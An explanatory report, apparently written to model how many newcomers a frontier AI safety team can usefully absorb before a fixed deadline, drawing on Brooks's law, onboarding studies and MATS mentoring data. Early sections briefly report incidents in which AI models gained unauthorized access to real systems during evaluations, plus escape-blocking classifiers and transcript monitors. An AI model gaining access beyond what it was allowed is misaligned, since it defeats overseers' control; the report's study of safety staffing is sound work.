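# Estimating how many newcomers a frontier AI safety team could usefully absorb in a crunch

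## The quantity to be estimated and the teams it concerns

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have safety teams that test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and investigate incidents. Much of this work has a deadline. A launch may be eight weeks off with half the evaluations still to run, or a board may want an incident explained by the end of the quarter. When management sees the strain and offers the team more people, the head of the team has to say how many.

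New staff add labour, but somebody has to train them, and their colleagues have to coordinate with them. Past some number of newcomers, this training and coordination take more work than the newcomers can do before the deadline. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that number for a frontier safety team. A rough estimate has to come from a small model whose inputs are assumptions rather than measurements.

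A *crunch* here means a period in which a team must finish safety work before a deadline it cannot move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) illustrates the work involved. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Over the following month it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and began an in-depth analysis of the incidents. It also paused its external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Being able to pause like this partly moves the deadline, which weakens the case for adding people quickly. The case is harder when the deadline is fixed,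 whether it is three weeks or nine months away.

### Brooks's law

Software managers have argued about this decision for fifty years, mostly in terms of Brooks's law. The computer scientist Fred Brooks stated the law in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Wikipedia's article *Brooks's law* gives three reasons for it.

One is training. People who join a project have to learn what the others have already done, and only the people doing the work can teach them, so output dips before it rises. A newcomer can even set the project back, as when a new programmer introduces bugs. In safety work, a newcomer could do similar damage by misjudging a review. Anthropic found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept the environments in use longer than they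 should have been. Anthropic does not say whether those reviewers were new to the job, but an untrained reviewer would probably make more such mistakes.

Communication is the second reason. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Growing a team by a third, from thirty people to forty, raises the number of pairs by 79%, from 435 to 780. Most pairs in a real team have little to say to each other, and the actual burden of communication depends heavily on how the team has divided its work.

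The third reason is that some work cannot be divided. Twice as many cleaners will clean a hotel's rooms in about half the time, but, in Brooks's example, "nine women can't make a baby in one month". Safety work includes both kinds. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward) faster than its systems could vet them, and a human had to rule on each one that the systems flagged. Those rulings can be divided among people almost as easily as hotel rooms. But ten more people would not make it ten times faster to work out whether a model knew that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's investigators do this by rerunning the model with targeted changes to its surroundings and inspecting its internal state, and what they learn from one experiment presumably shapes the next.

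Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and Wikipedia lists substantial exceptions to it. The law concerns projects that are already late. Steve McConnell, a writer on software engineering, argued in 1999 that it applies only to a project's final phases, and that managers of chaotic projects often think they have three weeks left when they have six months, which is enough time for new people to become productive. R. L. Gordon and J. C. Lamb advised managers to add more people than seem necessary and to add them early. Good programmers who already know the code need little training, as do people who take on a clear, separate job such as documentation. Splitting the project into smaller problems reduces the communication needed, provided that the pieces really are separate. A bad split makes matters worse because it discourages people from talking when their work is closely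 connected.

Each of these exceptions works by reducing one of the three kinds of extra work, or by allowing more time to make up for it. The reasons behind the law are therefore more useful than the law itself, which, taken literally, means that a late team should accept nobody. Once quantified, the reasons give different answers for different teams and deadlines, and later researchers built formal models on this basis. Brooks's projects could finish late, but a crunch ends on a fixed date, so here a staffing mistake has to be measured by the safety work left undone on that date.

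### Three meanings of "usefully absorb"

The *net gain* is the safety work that the newcomers do before the deadline, minus the work that the existing staff, the *incumbents*, don't do because they are mentoring, and minus the working time that everybody loses to the extra coordination. It is measured in *person-weeks*. One person-week is what one incumbent produces in a week with no mentoring or coordination to do. A net gain of 20 person-weeks means that the enlarged team finishes that much more work by the deadline than the original team would have.

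The number of newcomers the team could usefully absorb can mean the *best number*, at which net gain is largest; the *break-even number*, the largest number at which net gain is not yet negative; or the *mentor cap*, the largest number that the available mentors can supervise at once.

The best number of newcomers and the break-even number can be far apart. Suppose that each newcomer brings the same gain after mentoring, and that the time lost to coordination grows partly with the square of the number of newcomers, as it does when everybody coordinates with everybody. Net gain then follows a parabola that rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero, so the break-even number is twice the best number, apart from rounding. A manager who keeps accepting people as long as the total gain stays positive will end up with about twice as many newcomers as the team needed and little or no net gain.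 This mistake is easy to make because each newcomer may be visibly busy and competent, while the loss is spread thinly over everybody else's week.

The mentor cap is a separate limit, set by how many incumbents can teach and how many newcomers each can look after. It does not rise with the potential gain. The cap matters only if the best number is above it, in which case the team has to stop at the cap or leave somebody without a mentor.

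| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Incumbents: people on the team when the surge begins | 30 |
| *N* | Newcomers: people added during the crunch | the unknown |
| *T* | Crunch length: weeks from a newcomer's first working day to the deadline | varies |
| *r* | Ramp-up time: weeks until a newcomer's output is steady | 12 |
| *p* | Relative productivity: a ramped-up newcomer's output as a share of an incumbent's | 0.8 |
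| *m* | Mentor load: share of one incumbent's week that each newcomer takes during ramp-up | 0.25 |
| *k* | Coordination cost: share of a week that a person loses per colleague | 0.003 |
| *G* | Net gain, in person-weeks before the deadline | the result |

The values in the right-hand column are assumed for this example, as is a mentor cap of 20 (ten mentors with two newcomers each). The value of *k* is small, but it applies once for every colleague, so an incumbent with 29 colleagues loses 29 × 0.003, or 8.7%, of the week, about three and a half hours out of forty.

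Net gain deliberately excludes salaries, recruiting time and everything after the deadline. Recruiting time is excluded because *T* starts on the newcomer's first working day. A newcomer whose net gain is negative over an eight-week crunch may be among the team's best people a year later, so a company hiring for the long run should not use *G* to decide.

### How large safety teams are

Companies do not publish the size of their safety staff. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so at most about 3.4% worked full time on safety. After the companies declined to give numbers, Glass.ai, a London business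 intelligence firm, compiled the figures from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

This count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). But a search of public profiles will miss people who do not describe their work in public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across all its key teams. The objection serves the company's interests, but it has some merit. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap,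 many of its safety goals require people in many departments to work together across reporting lines. A count of job titles would include few of these people.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a narrower count of about 600 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety worldwide, across 67 active organizations. McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn presence and published research, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess. Readers of the post challenged several entries. One thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30. Another noticed that McAleese had only ever revised his earlier figures upwards, and inferred that the new total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

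McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, and Glass.ai counted 119. A few months of hiring may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. McAleese counted teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), while Glass.ai also counted people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health.

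Newer figures help only a little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing for a public share offering, gives its total headcount as about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, with no separate figure for safety staff. McAleese found that the number of technical safety staff had been growing by 21% a year. If that rate held, there would be around 730 worldwide in 2026.

People can disagree even about what counts as one team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that neither side disputed that separate leaders look after separate risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, these leaders all report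 to one head of safety. *E* depends on whether that makes one team or several. To estimate net gain, it is sensible to count the people who share the urgent piece of work and have to coordinate on it, regardless of the organization chart.

Thirty is a reasonable size for such a group. In McAleese's list, OpenAI has 15 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. Of two evaluators outside the companies, METR, a research nonprofit, has 31 and the UK government's AI Security Institute has 50. The median of the five is 31. If Glass.ai's wider count is more accurate, Anthropic alone has enough safety staff for about four teams of thirty, and the newcomers in a surge would join one or two of them.

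### Who the newcomers are

The counts also imply that a large surge at short notice will consist mainly of people who are not yet safety researchers. Twenty trained safety researchers would be about 3% of McAleese's worldwide total, and most of those people are already needed in their current safety jobs. The four companies, by contrast, have more than 10,000 employees who do other work.

An engineer who moves from another team in the same company already has an account, a laptop and a working knowledge of the code, and may know whom to ask when something breaks. The engineer still has to learn what an evaluation is supposed to detect and how a model might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. Companies can move such people in large numbers. In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers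 from model training to safeguards and security. It set strict criteria for each team to meet before its members went back to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The group of engineers was five times the size of the example team, but the move is weak evidence about how many people a team of thirty could take, because the engineers were spread over several kinds of work, much of it ordinary engineering, and Anthropic has not said how much of the existing staff's time they used.

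That same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and asked the builders to test and fix their own environments. Because they already knew the material, they could help the safety team without joining it, and the team hardly had to absorb them.

A trained safety researcher from outside the company has the opposite gap. They know the methods and the literature and can judge early on whether an experiment is worth running, but they have never seen the company's internal tools and may wait some time for access. An able engineer who is new to the field and the company has to learn both the research and the tools. Safety teams do recruit such engineers. In a notice on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, one team seeks research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills. That team also works with the company's fellows programme and with MATS,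 a scheme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, and people who come through those routes arrive partly trained.

The differences between these people mostly affect *r*, the length of the ramp-up, and *m*, the share of a mentor's week that it takes. A transferred engineer with a well-defined engineering task might need far less than twelve weeks, and an engineer new to both the field and the company might need more. The example uses a single set of values for a mixed group, and a team that knows who is coming should replace them.

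## Ramp-up: how soon newcomers produce useful work

This estimate assumes that a newcomer produces nothing on the first day, improves by the same amount every week and levels off after *r* weeks at a share *p* of an incumbent's output. With the example's assumed values of *r* = 12 and *p* = 0.8, the newcomer works at 0.4 of an incumbent's rate after six weeks and at 0.8 from the twelfth week onwards.

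### From a weekly rate to a total

The net gain depends on how much the newcomer produces in total before the deadline, which is the area under that line. When the crunch lasts longer than the ramp-up, the area consists of a triangle (*r* weeks long and *p* high) and a rectangle for the remaining *T* − *r* weeks:

*pr*/2 + *p*(*T* − *r*) = *p*(*T* − *r*/2)

In effect, the newcomer loses half of the ramp-up time and works at the full rate *p* for the rest of the crunch. Over 26 weeks, this gives 0.8 × (26 − 6) = 16 person-weeks.

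If the deadline comes before the ramp-up ends, the newcomer's total output is the area of a smaller triangle. Its length is *T* and its height is *pT*/*r*, the rate the newcomer has reached by the deadline, so the area is *pT*²/(2*r*). In an 8-week crunch this gives 0.8 × 64/24, or about 2.1 person-weeks. A newcomer is therefore worth 62% of an incumbent in the long crunch and 27% in the short one, before subtracting any output the rest of the team loses because of the newcomer.

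Because *T* is squared in the second formula, a newcomer with four weeks instead of eight produces a quarter as much, about half a person-week. Errors in *r* also matter more when time is short. In a 26-week crunch, each extra week of ramp-up reduces a newcomer's output by 0.4 person-weeks out of 16, but in an 8-week crunch, doubling the ramp-up from 12 weeks to 24 halves it.

Few people improve in a straight line. The table compares some other paths, all with *p* = 0.8.

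| Path to steady output | Total in 8 weeks | Total in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line over 12 weeks | 2.1 | 16.0 |
| S-curve over 12 weeks: slow, then fast, then slow | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Slow start over 12 weeks: output rises with the square of time | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Quick start over 12 weeks: the same curve turned around | 3.3 | 17.6 |
| Two weeks without access, then a straight line over 12 weeks | 1.2 | 14.4 |

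The S-curve here is half a cosine wave, with a weekly rate of *p*(1 − cos(π*t*/*r*))/2 after *t* weeks. Using it instead of a straight line doesn't change the total in the long crunch, because a newcomer who falls behind the line in the first six weeks makes up the same amount in the next six. A deadline at four weeks would leave no time to catch up, and the newcomer would produce about 0.3 person-weeks instead of 0.5. A team can act before anybody arrives to reduce the wait for accounts, since a two-week wait lowers the total by 10% in the long crunch and 44% in the short one.

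None of these paths goes below zero, but a newcomer's net contribution can. If others have to spend a week fixing a newcomer's early mistakes, the newcomer may never make up for that lost time in a short crunch.

### What researchers have measured

Studies of newcomers to software teams give some idea of *r*. The ones below describe work without today's AI tools, which may since have shortened ramp-up.

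For *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, Sim and Holt (1998) interviewed four newcomers and found seven patterns in how they settled into their teams. According to Mehrotra and Berry's summary of the main results in *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, mentoring worked but was an inefficient way to train people, administrative problems were a major frustration, and the first tasks were often open-ended. Four interviews can help identify what slows newcomers down, but they are too few to give a reliable estimate of how many weeks ramp-up takes.

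*Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) tracked how many tasks developers completed per month. The number levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to twelve months in a large one. Productivity adjusted for task difficulty was still rising after three years. The twelve-week ramp-up assumed here is in line with the smaller projects. If ramp-up took twelve months, as in the large project, a newcomer would produce only about 5 person-weeks in a 26-week crunch instead of 16.

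*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, used a much larger sample, drawn from the records of code changes in eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers. It defined ramp-up time as the time a new hire took to match the median existing employee, measured by check-ins (changes submitted to the shared code), lines changed or files changed. To protect confidential data, the paper gives each time only as a percentage of the longest one, so it provides no value for *r* in weeks. The results depended heavily on the measure. New hires typically matched their colleagues' number of check-ins after 32 to 45% of the longest time, depending on the product group, but their number of files changed only after 68 to 100%. Matching colleagues on files changed took at least one and a half times as long as matching them on check-ins, because changing many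 files requires a broad understanding of the system.

The timing of a new hire's first check-in did little to predict the length of the later ramp-up. The correlation was mostly weak, and more often negative than positive. Mid-level and senior hires took about 20% longer than entry-level hires to make their first check-in, and about 22% longer to match their colleagues on files changed. Perhaps managers gave the junior hires smaller tasks. Still, a safety team shouldn't assume that a more experienced hire will be useful sooner.

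Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months. About two thirds of those who answered the question reported that poor documentation had delayed their first check-in, and many also had to wait for access and permissions. The survey also asked whether joining shortly before a product release, a situation similar to joining in a crunch, delayed the first check-in. The most common answer was no effect in four of seven product groups and a severe delay in one. This is mildly encouraging, though a first check-in is a low standard for useful work.

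In a second paper with the main title *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) reported that new hires often took several weeks to become as productive as existing employees. Former interns and people who worked close to the core development team did better at first. Their advantage shrank with time but did not disappear.

Other research on onboarding gives much longer times. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which onboarding took more than six months, even for developers who had moved within the same company. The study itself interviewed 15 managers and 32 developers at Microsoft. The developers had recently changed teams or joined the company, and 11 of them were internal transfers. Ten of the managers regarded independence as the final checkpoint, meaning the developer could answer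 customers' questions, lead the work on complex features and contribute new ideas. The developers had all joined within the previous three months, so the interviews could not establish when they reached that point. With *r* at 26 weeks, a newcomer would produce 10.4 person-weeks of work in a 26-week crunch and about 1 in an 8-week one.

Much of the gap between "several weeks" and "more than six months" probably comes from these different standards. *r* should be closer to the time people take to match their colleagues' number of changes if the task is well defined, and closer to the time they take to become independent if it is research. A newcomer to a safety team may have a change accepted in the first week and still be unable to tell, months later, whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a fault in the test. Counts of code changes also leave out reviewing, debugging and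 planning. Rastogi and colleagues treated internal transfers as existing staff, so their figures don't measure how quickly transfers adapt.

The choice of first tasks may affect early ramp-up. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, studied 18 newcomers across 18 projects. Mehrotra and Berry later reanalysed 14 of the interviews to test whether newcomers settle in better when they begin with tasks for which ignorance of the field is harmless, or even useful because an outsider questions things that an expert takes for granted. The newcomers who settled in well had read product documentation, inspected test plans and coded simple features, while those who did not had written design documents, inspected code and sat in formal meetings. Mehrotra and Berry call the support for their hypothesis very marginal, and a sample of 14 is too small to provide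 strong support.

Four of the 14 had an unsuccessful start. One of them had been given critical tasks with too little support, in a job they were not qualified for. A safety team in a crunch could easily do the same to a newcomer, since most of its tasks are critical. Unsuccessful starts also lower the group's average, so a team that expects some of its newcomers to fail should use a *p* below 0.8 for the group.

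### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers

Anthropic's transfer of roughly 150 product engineers to security work was close to a company-wide surge. It began in early April 2026, more than three months before the company disclosed the unauthorized access by its models. Anthropic's security team started it because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were running autonomous AI agents at a scale the usual access controls were not built for, and new infrastructure was appearing quickly. The security work took precedence over everything else, including research where necessary, and product teams stopped developing most new features, so the engineers had few old duties competing for their time.

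Anthropic reports the results as changes to its systems. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations, tightened the isolated environments its workloads run in, and extended its monitoring of individual machines. It does not say how long the transferred engineers took to become useful, what share of the security work they did, or what criteria teams had to meet before returning to their old work.

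The engineers had about eleven weeks, from early April to early summer, which allows a rough inference about ramp-up. With a ramp-up of twelve weeks, they would have been learning the whole time, and each would have produced about 4 person-weeks of work. With a ramp-up of four weeks, each would have produced about 7. Most teams met strict criteria in the time, which fits the shorter ramp-up better, but the criteria may have been narrow, and the permanent security staff may have done the hardest parts. Tasks such as removing unnecessary accounts also suited people who already knew the company's systems. The case supports a short *r* for that kind of task but is only weak evidence about research.

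It also shows that a large effort can leave a gap elsewhere. Anthropic was extending its monitoring of AI agents during the same months, but the monitoring did not properly cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The incidents disclosed in July happened in a third party's test environment. More engineers would have helped only if someone had first noticed that evaluations needed closer monitoring, and newcomers from product work are less likely to notice this than people who run evaluations every week.

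In the autumn, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes this second group as technical staff. People from the training teams know how a model acquires its behaviour, so they should have less to learn about alignment than product engineers would.

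Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number can't be used to measure what the transferred staff produced, because Mathur does not attribute the fixes to them and Amodei compared the total with what AI-driven searches for vulnerabilities were finding across the industry.

Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Extra time especially helps people who are still learning. With the example's values, a newcomer with six weeks before the deadline produces 1.2 person-weeks of work, and one with twelve weeks produces 4.8.

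### Ramp-up time for each kind of newcomer

No study gives *r* for a frontier safety team, so the values below are estimates based on the software research and on what each kind of newcomer has to learn. All four rows keep *p* at 0.8 to isolate the effect of ramp-up.

| Newcomer | Assumed *r* (weeks) | Total in 8 weeks | Total in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from the same company, on a well-defined engineering task | 4 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
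| Safety researcher from outside | 10 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| Engineer from the same company, designing and interpreting evaluations | 12 | 2.1 | 16.0 |
| Engineer new to both the field and the company | 20 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The four-week ramp-up for the transferred engineer in the first row is shorter than the six months that Ju and colleagues cite because the engineer needs to learn only enough to do one kind of task, while the six months cover everything a developer has to learn about a new team. At Microsoft, a typical task on a team's list takes one to four weeks, so in four weeks a transferred engineer could finish at least one and know what the next involves. If the ramp-up took eight weeks, the total in a short crunch would fall from 4.8 to 3.2 person-weeks, still more than any other kind of newcomer in the table would produce.

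This is one reason for a company to fill implementation roles, such as building test environments or running monitors, from its own engineering staff. It can also move these engineers without a recruiting round, and much of the work does not require a safety background. A 2025 recruiting post for Anthropic's safeguards teams, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong background in machine learning but added, "No specific safety experience needed." The post does not indicate how long it took to train people without that experience.

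The same engineer needs longer to learn how to design an evaluation or interpret its results. Fellowships give a rough idea of how long. MATS has run its main programme for ten to twelve weeks, and recent Anthropic fellowships have lasted about four months. In that time, a carefully selected person with a mentor can usually complete one research project. Finishing a first project doesn't mean someone can produce work steadily, and the organizers presumably also considered budgets and academic calendars when they set the length. But if a good fellow needs three or four months for one project, twelve weeks is a fairly optimistic estimate for an engineer who knows the company, and someone who also has to learn its tools could easily need twenty.

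An experienced safety researcher from outside can skip most of this and mainly has to learn the company's systems. An estimate of ten weeks allows for some delay in getting access and for the finding that senior hires at Microsoft ramped up no faster than junior ones. Former fellows who return to the same company should need less time, perhaps six to eight weeks, if they get a head start like that of former interns at Microsoft.

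An equal mix of the four kinds would have an average *r* of 11.5 weeks, close to the twelve in the example. That average is good enough for planning a 26-week crunch. In an 8-week crunch it underestimates output, because the quickest newcomers produce a large part of the total. The four kinds produce an average of 2.7 person-weeks each, about a quarter more than the 2.1 that a single *r* of twelve weeks would give. The transferred engineer on a well-defined task produces nearly four times as much in eight weeks as the engineer who is new to everything, but only one and a half times as much in 26. A team with a short deadline should therefore decide which tasks it can hand over before deciding how many people to accept.

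## Mentoring: what each newcomer costs the existing staff

With *m* at 0.25, each newcomer takes ten hours of an incumbent's forty-hour week during the twelve-week ramp-up, or three person-weeks in total.

### When a newcomer pays back the training

Derek Jones, who blogs about software engineering, worked out a simple condition for this in *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014). He imagined a newcomer who produces nothing during training and works at a steady rate afterwards. By the deadline, the team has done the work it would have done anyway, minus the effort it put into training, plus what the newcomer produced once trained. The work it would have done anyway cancels out of the comparison, so the newcomer helps only if

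time left after training > training effort ÷ newcomer's later rate of output.

In the example's symbols, this is *T* − *r* > *mr*/*p*. Training takes three person-weeks of effort and the newcomer then works at a rate of 0.8, so making up for that effort takes 3.75 weeks after the twelve weeks of training. By this estimate, a crunch shorter than 15.75 weeks is too short for any newcomer to make up for the effort of training them.

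That is too pessimistic, because people do some useful work while they are still learning, as Jones himself pointed out. Suppose instead that output rises in a straight line, as in the earlier estimates of ramp-up. If the deadline comes after *T* weeks, before ramp-up ends, the newcomer has produced *pT*²/(2*r*) and has used *mT* of a mentor's time. The output is larger than the cost when

*T* > 2*mr*/*p*,

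which is 7.5 weeks with the example's values, less than half of what Jones's version gives. The formula holds only if the payback comes before the end of the ramp-up, which requires *m*/*p* to be at most one half. With heavier mentoring than that, the condition becomes *T* > *r*/2 + *mr*/*p*. A newcomer who took half of a mentor's week, for instance, would need 13.5 weeks to pay it back.

For the first 3.75 weeks, the newcomer produces less work each week than the mentor loses to mentoring, and by then the team is almost half a person-week behind. The newcomer then makes up that loss by 7.5 weeks. The net gain is 0.13 person-weeks, or about five hours, in an 8-week crunch and 13 person-weeks in a 26-week crunch.

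The table applies the same calculation to the four kinds of newcomer described earlier, with *m* at 0.25 and *p* at 0.8 for all of them. It leaves out coordination.

| Newcomer | Assumed *r* (weeks) | Payback time (weeks) | Gain after mentoring, 8 weeks | Gain after mentoring, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from the same company, on a well-defined engineering task | 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
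| Safety researcher from outside | 10 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| Engineer from the same company, designing and interpreting evaluations | 12 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| Engineer new to both the field and the company | 20 | 12.5 | −0.7 | 7.8 |

These estimates assume that a newcomer's output rises linearly. If it starts slowly and rises with the square of time, a newcomer who takes twelve weeks to reach full output needs 11.6 weeks, instead of 7.5, to make up for the mentoring time. A team that expects newcomers to contribute almost nothing in the first month should therefore not count on a net gain from them in a two-month crunch.

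The payback time depends on *m* and *r* only through their product, the total mentoring a newcomer needs. Halving the weekly mentoring doesn't reduce that total if the newcomer then takes twice as long to learn. In a 26-week crunch it does harm, because the mentoring still takes three person-weeks while the newcomer's output falls from 16 person-weeks to 11.2.

It is uncertain whether lighter mentoring slows people down that much. *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013) found that developers with mentors were roughly three times as active as those without. The results were preliminary, and the mentored developers presumably also spent more time on their projects, so mentoring may explain only part of the difference. But even a much smaller effect would make mentoring worth the staff time in a long crunch.

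### How many hours mentoring takes

Jones could find no data on how much effort goes into training a newcomer to a software project. He suggested recording every encounter between the newcomer and the existing staff, but saw that this would miss knock-on delays, such as when a third person is waiting for the mentor's own work while the mentor explains something. When a reader suggested that dividing a project into well-documented modules would make newcomers easier to add, he replied that the time goes into learning why things are the way they are and what the project is trying to achieve, rather than into learning the code, and that this background is scattered among the team.

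The closest thing to data on mentoring time in AI safety comes from MATS. Its *Summer 2026* describes the largest programme in MATS's history, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages, though the amount varies by research group. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One mentor who works on the theory of trustworthy AI offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting. In a MATS survey from the winter of 2023–24, participants reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three.

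Two hours is 5% of a working week. If *m* were 0.05, a newcomer's work would make up for the mentoring in a week and a half, and mentoring would hardly matter to the decision. The value in the example is five times as high, so we need a reason to choose one over the other.

The main reason is that somebody has to check a newcomer's work before the team relies on it. A fellow who misreads an experiment ends up with a weaker paper, and the mentor may not notice until the next weekly meeting, but if a newcomer misreads an evaluation during a crunch, the company may launch a model based on the mistake. An existing staff member therefore has to read the code, look at a sample of the transcripts and perhaps rerun part of the test. Scholars reporting how long their mentors spent communicating with them would not have counted much of this checking.

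Fellows also get a good deal of help from people other than their mentors. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by a member of MATS's staff, describes the default arrangement as a weekly 30-minute meeting with the mentor about research alone, while a research coach helps with everything else. A typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center spends about a quarter of the time working with other researchers or learning about their work. In a company, incumbents would have to provide that help too, so it belongs in *m* even if none of them is called a mentor. MATS is also selective, accepting about 15% of applicants in 2023, whereas a team in a crunch may have to take whoever is free.

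Ten hours a week could consist of two hours of meetings, three hours of answering questions, and five hours of reviewing and correcting work, though this division is a guess. Ten hours is probably too high for an engineer building a test environment, where automated tests catch many of the mistakes, and could be too low for someone interpreting results that only two or three people on the team understand. The payback time is three weeks if *m* is 0.1 and twelve weeks if *m* is 0.4.

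Mentoring takes time away from mentors' own research. In MATS's winter survey, 95% of mentors said taking on one more scholar would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. The benefits they most often reported were helping new researchers and gaining experience as mentors. Far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors expecting more than was possible in ten weeks. A team in a crunch wants newcomers to speed up their mentors' own work, and the crunch may last no longer than ten weeks.

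### The mentor cap

The team may have nobody free to mentor a newcomer, even one who would be well worth the mentoring. The example's cap of twenty newcomers assumes that each of the ten mentors can spend half the week mentoring, and it would be the same even if the crunch lasted a year. In general, the cap is the number of mentors, times the share of the week each can give, divided by *m*. If each newcomer needed twenty hours of mentoring a week instead of ten, the cap would fall to ten.

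Taking on newcomers up to the cap slows the team at first. Mentoring takes five of the team's thirty person-weeks every week, and after four weeks the team is about nine person-weeks behind where it would have been without the surge. A manager who checks progress after a month may conclude that the surge has failed, though by then the team has already done a third of the mentoring the surge requires.

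The cap applies to newcomers who are learning at the same time, so mentors can take a second group once the first has finished its twelve weeks. In a 26-week crunch, the second group would have fourteen weeks before the deadline. Each person in it would contribute 3.4 person-weeks after subtracting the mentors' time, compared with 13 for someone who came at the start.

The assumption of two newcomers per mentor lies within the range of MATS's ratios. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 15 mentors took on 60 scholars, or four each. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of the research, so even four scholars would have left most of the week free. Some mentors might have taken more, since each set a personal limit and MATS was short of money as well as mentors. By summer 2026 there were only 1.2 fellows per mentor, which may reflect several mentors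 sharing a project rather than greater caution. Mentors at Anthropic, for example, tend to supervise projects together and share infrastructure, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

When MATS surveyed its alumni, it found that the mentors who gave less value were generally those with very little time to spare. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety, and found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organizations. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, and an organization that grows too quickly may overwhelm its existing staff. Many organizations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, even when they have money to hire more.

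Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and he gives no figure for how many juniors are too many. MATS also trains junior researchers for these organizations, so it has an interest in how people see the shortage. Still, the interviews support treating supervision as a separate limit from money and the number of good applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, comes to the same conclusion. It relies heavily on Teichman's interviews but also mentions supporting research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses.

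Some larger, well-established organizations were an exception, because they had room for more people but could not get approval to hire them. A frontier company's safety team may be in that position in normal times, with mentors who have time to spare. If so, it can absorb people quickly when a crunch begins and management lifts the limit. But the crunch also takes up the mentors' time, so the head of the team should ask them how much they have now.

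The interviews also cast doubt on the assumption that mentoring stops when ramp-up ends. Some organizations told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A newcomer may produce steadily after twelve weeks and still need somebody to choose the next experiment. If each newcomer kept taking a tenth of an incumbent's week until the end of a 26-week crunch, the gain per newcomer would fall from 13 person-weeks to 11.6. The mentors would also have less time for a second group.

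Mentors can give half of their week only if somebody takes away half of their work. The developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) wanted mentors to be trained in mentoring and employers to count the time as part of the job. It is tempting to skip both in a crunch, but a mentor who keeps a full load of evaluations will mentor only in whatever time is left, and the cap of twenty won't hold in practice.

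### Mistakes that nobody catches

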